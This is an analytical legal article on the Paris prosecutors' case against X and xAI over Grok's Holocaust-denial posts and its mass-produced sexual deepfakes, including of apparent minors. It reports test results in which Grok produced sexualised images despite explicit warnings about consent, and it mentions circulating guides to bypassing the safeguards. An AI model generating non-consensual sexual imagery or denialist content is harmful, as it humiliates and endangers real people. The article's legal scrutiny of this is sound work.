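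Of the three companies and two people that the prosecutors want placed under formal investigation, the companies should therefore not face the accusation of Holocaust denial. Yaccarino had left X four months before the post, so only Musk could realistically face it, unless the judges find other relevant posts from her time there.

The government wants to end the exclusion for some offences. Article 8 of its bill against racism and antisemitism, dated 9 July 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine*, 2026), would make companies liable for contesting crimes against humanity, glorifying war crimes or crimes against humanity, and inciting discrimination, hatred or violence. The usual conditions for company liability would still apply. A company that contested crimes against humanity could be fined up to €225,000. A court could also order it to publicise the judgment and bar it from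 public aid for up to five years.

The bill was a response to EU law rather than to Grok. A 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to make companies liable for such offences, and the European Commission had found fault with French law on this point. The government considered extending liability to all press offences, but decided that this would disrupt the 1881 law too much. The Conseil d'Etat saw no constitutional obstacle to the narrower change. Individuals would remain subject to the cascade.

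The government's impact study says that article 8 should apply immediately to pending cases, under the principles of criminal procedure. This looks wrong for Grok's November posts. Making companies punishable for the first time changes who can commit the offence, not just the procedure. Article 112-1 of the Penal Code allows punishment only for acts that were offences when they took place, and a harsher law cannot apply to earlier acts. X Corp and xAI would have a strong objection if prosecutors used the new rule against them for a post from 2025.

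Article 4 of the bill would also specify that contesting the Holocaust includes denying it, or minimising or trivialising it outrageously. The Conseil d'Etat says this would write existing case law into the statute, so it should make little difference to how the law treats a post as blunt as Grok's.

Article 7 of the bill could matter more if something similar happens again. It would let specially authorised police officers ask a publisher or host to remove content that manifestly breaks article 24 bis and could seriously disturb public order. A host that failed to comply within 24 hours would commit an offence, and a company could be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. If police had made such a request on the Monday, a host would have had to remove Grok's post by Tuesday. The Sénat is due to debate the bill on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte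 contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026).

### "Facilitated" by Grok

In February 2026 the prosecutors listed the offence as contesting crimes against humanity. In the 7 May communiqué, the Parquet de Paris (2026) added that Grok had "facilitated" it. The accusation therefore clearly concerns Grok's output, not only denial that users wrote themselves. The wording also suggests that the prosecutors regard Grok as a means of committing the offence and still have to identify the human offender.

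The word does not make clear who contested the Holocaust. It is not part of the definition in article 24 bis. The Penal Code's rule on complicity uses the same verb, but software cannot be an accomplice, and the prosecutors have not alleged complicity in this offence. They could mean that a user contested the Holocaust with Grok's help, or that Musk did so by publishing Grok's reply. The evidence of intent would be different in each case.

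This vagueness would matter less for most of the other suspected offences, because judges can usually change the legal classification of the facts. But in press cases, the document that starts the prosecution must specify the words at issue and the law that applies, and neither can be changed later. The prosecutors' request to the judges, which is not public, may well be more precise than their communiqué. If it isn't, the defence could ask the investigating chamber to annul this part of the case before anyone decides whether a chatbot's owner can be guilty of Holocaust denial.

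## January 2026: sexual deepfakes are added to the case

### How Grok's replies became publications

At the end of December 2025, six weeks after Grok's posts about Auschwitz, large numbers of X users began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. They tagged Grok under a picture, asked in ordinary words for fewer clothes or a sexual pose, and got the edited picture as a public reply. Users did not need to trick the software or get around a filter, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

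Software for faking nude pictures was not new, but it normally gives the picture to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to share it. Grok's public account published the picture in response to the request, directly under the original photograph, where the victim's friends and followers were likely to see it. CREATe (2026), a British research centre, explains that X also has a private version of Grok, and that users can choose to post what it makes.

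In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than 95% were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for an image. The reply figures cover every kind of request, including fact-checks, so they do not measure how many of the edited photographs belonged to somebody else.

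Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They traced the jump to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. But X had launched an image feature two days earlier, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, so Musk's post was probably not the only cause.

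### How many of the images were sexual?

AI Forensics, the New York Times and the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each used AI models to classify a sample of Grok's public images.

| Study | Dates covered | Images examined | Main result | Apparent minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger, in any clothing |
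| Conger and colleagues, for the New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | No estimate |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 101 sexualised images of children, or 0.5% |

CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised. CCDH applied that share to the approximately 4.6 million images Grok had posted in those 11 days and estimated that three million were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The newspaper used its lower percentage to estimate 1.8 million over nine days.

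The percentages differ partly because the studies counted different things. CCDH included anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The newspaper counted only women. About 43% of Bouchaud's images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%. This agreement is reassuring because AI Forensics and CCDH both campaign for stricter control of platforms, and Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over research that found a rise in hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January.

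The figures for minors are much less certain. Bouchaud's 2% includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in ordinary clothes, and it relies on Google's Gemini model to guess ages from pictures. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Some of the generated images showed children who looked younger than five. CCDH extrapolated from its 101 images to about 23,000 images of children. With so few images, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen that range.

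Musk said on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. The two counts include minors in bikinis and other revealing clothes, so they do not contradict his statement.

None of the studies shows how many images broke French law. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or determine whether people had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total may therefore include pictures that people edited of themselves, or realistic pictures of people who do not exist. The studies counted images, not victims, and did not estimate how many victims lived in France. Bouchaud found that French was the fourth most common language in posts mentioning Grok, after English, Spanish and Portuguese, but this ranking includes posts by French speakers in other countries.

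### The referrals of 2 January

On Friday 2 January, Reuters journalists counted 102 requests in ten minutes for Grok to put people in bikinis, according to the security company Bitdefender. Two French members of parliament, Éric Bothorel and Arthur Delaporte, contacted the Paris prosecutor's office that day. Bothorel's complaint had helped start the case a year earlier, and Delaporte, a Socialist, was behind the TikTok complaint. The office told The Record that the two men had reported sexually explicit deepfakes, "notably featuring minors" (*European regulators take aim at X after Grok creates deepfake of minor*). Earlier that week, Grok had responded to a request to remove clothing from a picture of a 14-year-old actress.

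Government ministers also reported the content to prosecutors on 2 January, calling it "sexual and sexist" and "manifestly illegal", according to Rose's *French ministers report Grok's sex-related content on the X platform to prosecutors* (2026). As with the Holocaust posts, they relied on article 40, and they alerted Pharos to get the images removed immediately. They also asked the regulator Arcom to examine whether X had neglected its duty to prevent and reduce the spread of illegal content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government announced investigation into X over Grok-generated sexist and sexual content* (2026).

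The prosecutors told Politico that "these facts have been added to the existing investigation into X", so they did not open a new case (Durand, Herrero and Marzolf, *France*, 2026).

They gave no reason in that statement, but there were practical arguments for a single investigation. Because of the Holocaust posts, the cybercrime section was already examining how Grok worked. It would want much the same evidence about the deepfakes, such as xAI's instructions to the chatbot, the results of any safety tests, and messages showing which managers knew about problems. Separate investigators would have had to ask X for all this again.

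X could reasonably object that the case was turning into a general inquiry into the company. By January it covered the ranking of posts, the extraction of data, Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, which have little in common beyond their connection to X. Combining them also has a legal effect, because some of the suspected offences carry the organised-group label, which can allow wiretaps and similar measures. Sexual deepfakes do not carry that label. Prosecutors cannot use such measures to investigate an offence that does not qualify, but French law lets them use evidence of other offences that the measures happen to reveal.

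It is not clear how many people in France filed criminal complaints themselves. Paganini (2026), in *French authorities investigate AI ‘undressing’ deepfakes on X*, wrote that hundreds of women and teenagers had reported manipulated images, but reporting an image is not the same as filing a criminal complaint. In February, the Parquet de Paris cited reports about how Grok operated on X to explain why it had widened the case, but gave no number of victims. Prosecutors need a victim's complaint for some privacy offences, such as photographing somebody in a private place without permission, but not for sexual deepfakes. They would still have to prove that the people in the deepfakes had not consented, most obviously through those people's testimony.

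### Arcom's warning

Arcom, the French media regulator, publicly warned on 15 January that X would be liable if it failed to act on reports of child abuse images or non-consensual sexual images made by Grok, according to MLex's *X warned by French media regulator on Grok’s sexualized images* (2026). The regulator said that platforms must make it easy to flag illegal content and have a human review disputed decisions. People whose reports X mishandled could complain to Arcom. Arcom would gather evidence to enforce the Digital Services Act, and might pass matters to French prosecutors or the regulator in Ireland.

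This gave victims recourse if X ignored them, but the procedure starts only once an image is online and somebody has found it. That suits a network where users upload images the company cannot know about in advance. It is less satisfactory when the company's own chatbot makes the image, since the company could have stopped Grok from making it.

The European Commission, which later opened its own case over Grok, had ordered X on 8 January to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of 2026. That order could also help the French investigators if it kept X from deleting messages they want to see.

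### Article 226-8-1 of the Penal Code

France already had a law against fake images, Article 226-8 of the Penal Code, which punishes anyone who publishes a montage of a person's words or image without consent, unless it is obviously a montage or is labelled as one. The law works well enough for an invented quotation or a faked photograph of a politician, where the main harm is that people believe it, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

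Parliament created a separate offence in a law of 21 May 2024. Article 226-8-1 applies to anyone who shows the public, or a third party, a sexual montage made with a person's words or image without that person's consent. It also covers sexual images and sound generated by an algorithm. The Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024) explains to prosecutors and judges that the article has no exception for fakes that are obvious or labelled as made with AI.

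The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, or three years and €75,000 if the offender publishes the content online. A company could be fined up to €375,000. The article applies to acts committed since 23 May 2024, so it covers all the images from the winter of 2025–26.

On 2 January the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris) quoted the lower penalty to Durand and colleagues, even though a post on X is clearly online. By May, the Parquet de Paris was describing the offence in its online form, which carries an extra year in prison. That extra year brings the offence up to the threshold for a search without the occupant's consent, though prosecutors could have met the threshold with the other suspected offences anyway.

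Courts can impose sentences far below these maximums. AlgorithmWatch's *In Small Towns Across France, Victims Face an Uphill Battle for Justice* describes a case in Normandy, unconnected with Grok, in which a 20-year-old man made sexual deepfakes of 13 teenage girls. He apparently wanted revenge on one girl who he said had rejected him, and included her friends to divert suspicion. He received a two-year suspended sentence and had to pay each victim €1,000. Investigators had also found videos of child rape on his computer equipment.

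A court can also suspend the accounts an offender used, for up to six months on a first conviction. The platform must then block those accounts or pay a fine of up to €75,000. The rule makes sense for users who abuse someone else's platform, but it is awkward for Grok's account because X, which would have to block it, belongs to the same group as the company that makes Grok.

### Testing the law on one picture

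Suppose a woman in Lyon posts a photo of herself at a friend's wedding. A man she has never met replies, tags Grok and asks it to put her in a transparent bikini. Grok posts an edited picture in which her face is unchanged and her breasts are visible through the fabric.

Her body in the picture is invented, but an algorithm has reproduced her image and people can recognise her. The defence would gain little by disputing this.

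A court would very probably find the picture sexual, because it exposes her breasts and the man asked for transparent clothing. An opaque bikini would be a harder case, because the article does not define "sexual". X could point out that people often post beach photographs of themselves in bikinis, and ask for a strict reading of the article. The best reply is that the woman was dressed for a wedding and somebody undressed her for other people to look at, which gives the picture a sexual meaning that a beach photograph does not have. AI Forensics and CCDH both included swimwear in their counts, so if an opaque bikini is not enough, a large part of the images falls outside the article.

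AI Forensics argues that laws should cover more than sexually explicit pictures, and gives the example of using AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. Such a picture could be deeply humiliating, but article 226-8-1 would probably not cover it.

Consent is a simpler question. The woman let other people see the wedding photograph when she posted it, but she did not agree to a sexual version. Agreeing to one edit also does not mean agreeing to another. Bouchaud found teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as being shown as a ballerina, before other users asked for sexual versions. The woman in Lyon can tell investigators that she did not consent, but prosecutors would have a harder time proving a lack of consent if nobody has identified the person in the image.

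Grok's public replies are much easier to prosecute than private use of the same software. Anyone who opens the thread can see the reply, so it has clearly been published. If the man had made the picture in the Grok app and shown it to no one, prosecutors could still argue that xAI had shown it to him and that he was the "third party", but this would be a bold reading of an article aimed at people who spread such images.

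Readers of the thread can also see the man's request and Grok's name on the reply, so nobody is likely to mistake the picture for a real photograph. That might defeat a prosecution under article 226-8, but it makes no difference under article 226-8-1.

### Who published it?

The man who asked Grok for the sexual edit is the easiest person to prosecute, because he chose the photograph and knew that Grok would answer in public. On 3 January, Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences "as if they upload illegal content". xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces, according to AI Forensics. But a company cannot use a contract to escape criminal liability, and others could still be liable even if the man is guilty.

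Musk's comparison with uploading is also imperfect, because a person who uploads a picture can look at it before deciding to publish, while the man in the example first saw the picture when everybody else could.

The prosecutors have not alleged complicity in this offence, which suggests they may think the companies or their managers published the images themselves, and did not just help users publish them. X Corp may argue that it only hosted the images. The offence is in the Penal Code, not the press law, so the exemption that should protect companies from the Holocaust denial accusation should not apply. A court could then convict X Corp or xAI if it identified a responsible manager or representative.

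That person must also have acted intentionally. No manager is likely to have known about the wedding photograph, so the prosecutors would have to rely on more general knowledge. They could argue that managers intended to publish sexual deepfakes if they knew Grok was posting them in large numbers and left the function switched on. The defence would reply that the article protects a particular person who has not consented, and that nobody can intend to publish a picture they do not know exists. The prosecutors' argument seems fairly strong for images posted after the complaints became public, and weaker for those posted in the first few days. It would be stronger if internal messages showed that managers discussed turning the function off and decided not to.

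The prosecutors investigating X are also pursuing the suspected operator of CFake, a site created in 2007 that carried large numbers of sexual deepfakes. On 12 June 2026 the Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that it had brought him before the judicial authorities. The US Department of Justice had alerted the prosecutors in May and sent them a server seized in the United States, weeks after refusing to help them with X. Intent should be easier to prove in the CFake case, because anyone running a site full of sexual deepfakes would know what it was publishing. Grok has many other uses, so xAI can more plausibly say that it never wanted these images.

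### How X and xAI restricted Grok

Grok kept editing pictures for several days after the complaints began. According to Rose, Grok's account posted on 2 January that "lapses in safeguards" had led to images of minors in minimal clothing and that improvements were under way. X's safety team then issued a statement focused on child abuse images, although, as Indicator pointed out, sexual deepfakes of adults are also illegal in many countries.

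Meanwhile, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that a surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but did not mention the images. Musk published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features on 7 and 8 January, by Indicator's count. Investigators might see a commercial motive for leaving the function on, although the posts do not show that either man attributed the growth to deepfakes.

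On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and Grok announced the change the next day. The number of images fell significantly. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. The argument for charging was that X would have the payment details of anyone who misused Grok, but Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. The separate Grok app still made pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

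This first restriction reduced the number of people who could make sexual deepfakes but did not ban the deepfakes. Whether the user paid makes no legal difference for a French victim.

X went further on 14 January, saying it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers, DW reported. Image creation through the account remained limited to subscribers. X also promised to block content in places where it broke local law, according to PBS. X therefore had to work out what French law prohibits, which is not obvious for something like an opaque bikini.

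### Did the restrictions work?

The restrictions mostly worked on Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that the proportion of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. X announced the editing block only on the 14th, so it had probably tightened its filters earlier without saying so. In the following week, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues.

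X was slower to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Holyrood. An outside group had found these images with a random sample, so X, which has all the posts, should have been able to find them too.

The restrictions had much less effect outside Grok's public account. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics had examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The group did not explain in its brief how it had selected the conversations, so the finding is weak evidence of how people use Grok in general, but it shows that the software could still make such images on 20 January. AI Forensics passed on suspected images of minors and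 deepfakes of politicians to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports child abuse images.

Nine journalists tested Grok more systematically for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave it photographs and requests modelled on real abuse, and often said that the person pictured did not consent. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the journalists had told it that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. Five days later, it complied with 29 of 43 requests, according to Malwarebytes' summary. The drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance because there were so few requests. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so Grok's results were technically avoidable.

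The test came out on 3 February, the day investigators searched X's Paris offices. It is damaging to xAI because the chatbot produced pictures despite explicit warnings about consent. It is less useful for proving the offence in article 226-8-1, because giving a picture to the journalist who requested it is not the same as publishing it on X. Prosecutors would do better to use it as evidence of how xAI designed its safeguards.

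The January restrictions could help either side. They show that X and xAI could reduce the abuse within days, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could control what Grok posted. The defence can answer that the companies acted once they understood the problem, and that fixing a product does not mean admitting they intended it to cause harm. Prosecutors would need to know when managers first learned of the problem and how long the changes took to build.

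Sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official were still accessible on Grok's website in June 2026, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which drew on a Wired investigation. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. In its stock market listing documents, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. If anyone can open such a picture on Grok's website, it is public in much the same way as a reply on X. But the website belongs to xAI, so X Corp would not be the network displaying the picture.

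## February 2026: the search of X's Paris offices and the seven suspected offences

### The search

The cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office and gendarmes from UNCyber searched X's French offices on Tuesday 3 February 2026. The offices are in the second arrondissement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Unit of Paris Prosecutors Raid Elon Musk’s X Offices in France*. In a communiqué that day, the Parquet de Paris (2026) said Europol, the EU's police agency, was present.

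Europol's cybercrime centre supplied expertise and sent one analyst to Paris, according to Eurasia Review's *Europol Supports French Investigation Into Alleged Criminal Activity Linked To Platform X*. The analyst could help the gendarmes understand what they found but had no power to search or seize anything, because the EU treaties leave coercive measures to national authorities. Some reports overstated Europol's role. TASS, the Russian state news agency, listed it among those who raided the offices.

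SpaceX had announced its purchase of xAI the day before the search (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). The timing was probably a coincidence, because a search of this kind takes more than a day to prepare.

The prosecutors did not say which legal power they used. X objected strongly to the search, so it presumably had not consented in writing. The remaining possibility is that a liberty and custody judge authorised it. All the suspected offences except denial of crimes against humanity carry a long enough sentence for a judge to do so.

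Creatives Unite's *French Authorities Raid X Headquarters in Expanding Cybercrime Investigation* reported that prosecutors had invoked provisions usually reserved for organised crime, which allow wiretaps and surveillance. Those powers had been available since July 2025, and investigators do not need them to search an office in the daytime. No public evidence shows that they tapped anyone's phone.

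It is also unclear what the investigators took away. Creatives Unite reported that they seized materials but did not describe them. Two days after the search, the French law firm DDG wrote in *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026) that the investigators wanted data on content moderation, technical information about the ranking algorithms, material on Grok, and internal documents about governance and decision-making. The firm did not say how it knew this, and a lawyer could have guessed most of the list from the suspected offences.

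Computers in X's Paris offices may hold messages between French staff and managers in the United States, for example about complaints from French authorities. Such messages could show who made decisions and what they knew at the time, which for several of the suspected offences would be more useful than X's ranking software. The company had refused to hand over that software seven months before the search, and the master copy is unlikely to be kept in the Paris offices.

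The prosecutors also announced the search on X, in a post that Gamereactor's *French cybercrime unit has entered and is searching Musk's X office* quoted in English. In the same post, they said their office was leaving the network and directed readers to LinkedIn and Instagram. They gave no reason, and their communiqué does not mention the departure. Ynetnews' *French authorities raid X offices in Paris, summon Musk* described the departure as a protest and a signal of mistrust. The prosecutors had good reason not to depend on a company they suspect of serious offences for official announcements, but announcing the departure together with the search was unwise because it made a step in a criminal case look like part of a public quarrel.

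### The seven suspected offences

The prosecutors named two suspected offences in July 2025 and listed seven in February 2026. The communiqué has no article numbers, so the articles below are those whose wording matches the prosecutors' descriptions. All are in the Penal Code except article 24 bis.

| Suspected offence | Article | Maximum penalty for an individual | Conduct it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
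| Complicity in possessing child abuse images | 227-23 | 5 years and €75,000 | Knowingly helping someone to keep such images |
| Complicity in distributing child abuse images, as an organised group | 227-23 | 10 years and €500,000 | Knowingly helping others to spread or offer such images |
| Sexual deepfakes | 226-8-1 | 3 years and €75,000 if online | Showing others sexual fakes of a person who has not consented |
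| Denial of crimes against humanity | 24 bis of the 1881 press law | 1 year and €45,000 | Publicly contesting crimes such as the Holocaust |
| Fraudulent extraction of data, as an organised group | 323-3 and 323-4-1 | 10 years and €300,000 | Taking data from a computer system by fraud |
| Falsifying the operation of a data processing system, as an organised group | 323-2 and 323-4-1 | 10 years and €300,000 | Distorting how a computer system works |
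| Administering an illicit online platform, as an organised group | 323-3-2 | 10 years and €1 million | Breaching certain platform duties and knowingly letting users deal in manifestly illicit goods, content or services |

If a French court convicts someone of several offences in one trial, it can impose a prison sentence no longer than the highest maximum for any one of them, which here is ten years.

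The communiqué says the prosecutors widened the case because of the reports about Grok, but does not explain why they added the suspected offences involving child abuse images or the illicit platform.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Paris police raid X offices as part of expanded criminal probe* (2026), the Paris prosecutor's office told journalists that child abuse images appeared to have proliferated on X in 2025, after the company apparently changed its detection tools and the number of images it flagged fell. The office also complained that X had stopped granting requests to identify users in separate hate speech investigations. It said that Grok had failed to comply with French law by generating and spreading child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and antisemitic content.

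The prosecutors may therefore suspect both that X made it easier for its users to share child abuse images and that Grok generated some itself. They have not said publicly whether the two offences under article 227-23 cover both suspicions.

### The law on child abuse images

Article 227-23 punishes people who make, distribute, acquire or keep child abuse images, and people who regularly view them online. The basic penalty for distribution is five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. It rises to seven years and €100,000 if the offender uses an electronic network to reach the public at large. The Centre Hubertine Auclert (2022), a French equality organisation, gives the example of someone posting an intimate photograph of a minor on Facebook or Twitter. The maximum for an organised group is ten years and €500,000, according to the text reproduced by the Council of Europe.

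Possession used to carry two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. In January 2020, members of parliament adopted a government proposal, Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No 257* (2020), to raise this to the current five years and €75,000.

The article covers any "image or representation" of a minor. French courts have applied it to drawings of imaginary children, so it can also apply to Grok's images of children who do not exist. A clause reproduced in OSSIR's *Droit informatique* (2004) extends it to pornographic images of people who look like minors, unless they are shown to have been adults when the image was made.

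However, the image must be pornographic, and the article does not define that word. A generated picture of a girl in a bikini might not qualify, which could exclude much of what Grok made. A sexual picture of a real, identifiable minor can also fall under the deepfake offence. The child-protection association e-Enfance (2026), a civil party in the case, described that offence as covering people's images, "notably" those of minors.

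If a man uses an X account to share abuse videos with other users, he commits the main offence, and those who keep copies commit the offence of possession. X stores the videos and delivers them to anyone who opens his posts. To prove X complicit, prosecutors would need to show that one of its managers or representatives knowingly helped through a positive act.

The detection tools matter here because replacing one or switching it off is an act by the company. If X's managers knew that a change would let far more abuse images through and made it anyway, prosecutors could argue that they knowingly helped. The defence would say that managers who replace one tool with another are trying to find such images, and that a tool that works badly is a failure rather than assistance. It could add that complicity means helping with a particular offence, and that nobody at X knew of the man or his videos.

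The organised-group label is easier to understand for these offences than for the computer offences. French courts generally treat it as a feature of the offence itself, so it also applies to accomplices. The group could therefore be a ring of users who planned to trade images, and prosecutors would not necessarily have to prove that X's managers had formed one. Prosecutors have applied the label only to distribution, although article 227-23 would also allow it for possession.

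### Why complicity applies to one kind of image

In its February press release, the Paris prosecutor's office used the word "complicity" for the child abuse images but not for the sexual deepfakes. It made the same distinction in May, so the wording was probably deliberate.

The most likely explanation is still that the prosecutors see the companies or their managers as publishers of the deepfakes. This would fit the fact that Grok posts the deepfakes from its own account, while users upload the child abuse images. It would also mean that the prosecutors would not have to prove that a user committed an offence in the case of the deepfakes, whereas for the child abuse images they must prove both a user's offence and that a manager knowingly helped.

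But if Grok's posts are the companies' own publications, any child abuse images it made should be too, and the prosecutors would have no reason to allege complicity. They did so even though they told the press that Grok had generated such images. They may be using the deepfake offence for Grok's pictures of real minors, or they may not have settled on a theory when they wrote the list. Their wording does not bind a court, because judges can reclassify offences under the Penal Code.

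### The 81.4% fall in X's reports

Ynetnews reported that, according to French prosecutors, X's reports of child abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) fell by 81.4% between June and October 2025. NCMEC is an American non-profit that collects such reports from technology companies and passes them to police in the countries concerned.

The figure is not in the communiqué, and Ynetnews cited no document for it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the office's statement about the fall but quoted no percentage. Ynetnews also misstated another figure in the same article. AI Forensics had found that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire, but Ynetnews reported that more than half were "sexually explicit deepfakes of women". The prosecutors seem to have described a large fall, but its exact size needs a better source.

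It is not clear whether the figure counts all the reports X sent to NCMEC worldwide or only those concerning France. French investigators could count the French reports more easily, because NCMEC sends them to the police unit that deals with crimes against minors. Ynetnews also did not explain whether the calculation compares the month of June with the month of October. If it does, X sent about 19 reports in October for every 100 it sent in June. NCMEC's *Conduire le plaidoyer avec des données et des perspectives* announced new data in May 2026 for the second half of 2025 and for the whole year, but half-yearly totals would not reproduce a comparison that starts in June.

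A fall in reports does not mean there were fewer images. American law requires platforms to report the child abuse material they know about, as Senator Marsha Blackburn reminded Yaccarino in an April 2025 letter (U.S. Senate, 2025), but not to search for it. A company that searches less, or searches badly, can therefore send fewer reports without breaking that law.

French police rely heavily on platforms to detect crimes against minors. According to the Assemblée nationale, the police unit for these crimes told a parliamentary inquiry that it received about 170,000 reports in 2024, of which 164,516, or about 97%, came from platforms' own detection through the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). If X stops finding abuse images, French investigators lose most of their leads about its users.

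#### Did a new detection tool cause it?

X changed how it detects child abuse images at around that time. In June 2025, Thorn, a Californian non-profit that supplies software for finding such images, told NBC News that it had ended its contract with X because the company had stopped paying its invoices. X said it was moving towards its own technology, according to the NBC report quoted in Techdirt's *Musk’s ‘Priority #1’ Disaster*. Such tools typically compare files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and some also try to recognise new ones. A replacement with fewer fingerprints or a stricter threshold would flag fewer files.

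e-Enfance described the change differently. It said that it had warned Arcom about "the stopping" of X's system for detecting child abuse content, and did not mention a replacement. The association is a trusted flagger, which means that platforms must give priority to its reports, so it has direct experience of how X responds. But it cannot see X's internal tools, and someone outside the company could easily mistake a weak new system for none at all.

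A new tool is the most natural explanation for a sudden fall of this size, but there are others:

- **Different counting.** NCMEC lets companies combine many related incidents into one report, so a company can send fewer reports about the same amount of material. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, has shown how much the reporting form can mislead. A single ambiguous checkbox led people to misread the scale of AI-related abuse for months. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, of which more than 1.1 million came from Amazon's checks of its AI training data.
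- **An unusual June.** If one wave of accounts produced many reports in June, October would look low by comparison even with the same tool. Monthly figures for a longer period would settle this.
- **Fewer images on X.** The company may have removed the worst accounts. The prosecutors believe the opposite, but they have not published the evidence that images proliferated.
- **A delay.** X might have gone on finding images while it rebuilt the system that sends reports, in which case the numbers should have recovered later.

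Two other possible causes do not fit the dates. Encryption stops a company from scanning private messages, but X launched its encrypted chat in November 2025, according to NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. EU privacy law can also prevent scanning when the temporary exemption that allows it lapses. An earlier lapse cut reports concerning the EU by about 58%, by NCMEC's count, but the latest lapse began only in April 2026.

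X has given no public explanation of the decline beyond its June 2025 statement about moving to its own technology. Its statement on the day of the search did not mention detection tools. Investigators could test the main explanation fairly easily by running the old and new tools on the same set of known images. They would then have to find out whether X's managers knew about any difference. Blackburn's letter shows that Yaccarino received a warning about X's reporting before the decline began, but not that she or anyone else knew the new tool was worse. Yaccarino left in July, so she could be held responsible for a decision to change tools, but hardly for leaving a bad one in place until October.

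### Administering an illicit online platform

Parliament created this offence in January 2023 to deal with markets for drugs and weapons on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. Mullenex (2026), in *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*, explains that a 2024 law extended it to online platforms in general and that a June 2025 law tied it explicitly to the Digital Services Act. The 2025 law also raised the maximum prison term from five to seven years and the maximum fine from €150,000 to €500,000, with higher penalties for an organised group. The harsher penalties apply only to acts committed from 15 June 2025, a few weeks before Yaccarino left X.

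In February the prosecutors called the offence "illicit online platform", which sounds as if X itself were illegal. In May they wrote of running a platform "to permit illicit transactions", which is closer to the article. A court has to find two things to convict.

First, the platform must either admit only people who use anonymising techniques, as a dark web market does, or breach certain legal duties. Anyone with an ordinary browser can use X, so prosecutors must show that it breached those duties. They are to keep certain data about users, publish reports on moderation, provide a working procedure for reporting illegal content, and notify the authorities of suspected offences that threaten someone's life or safety.

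Second, the person running the platform must knowingly let users deal in products, content or services that are manifestly illegal to sell, offer, acquire or possess.

e-Enfance's complaints to Arcom are relevant to the first requirement. It told the regulator that accounts and posts it had reported stayed online, that appeals led nowhere, and that X blocked some content only in France. The first complaint could help to show that X's reporting procedure did not work. The second concerns a part of the Digital Services Act that article 323-3-2 does not mention, and blocking content in France may be all that French law requires. X's refusal to identify users might also become relevant, but only if it had failed to keep the data. Refusing to hand data over is a different matter.

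The European Commission had already fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to Corbet, the breaches included a misleading use of blue check marks. Article 323-3-2 contains no duty about check marks, so the fine does little to prove this offence.

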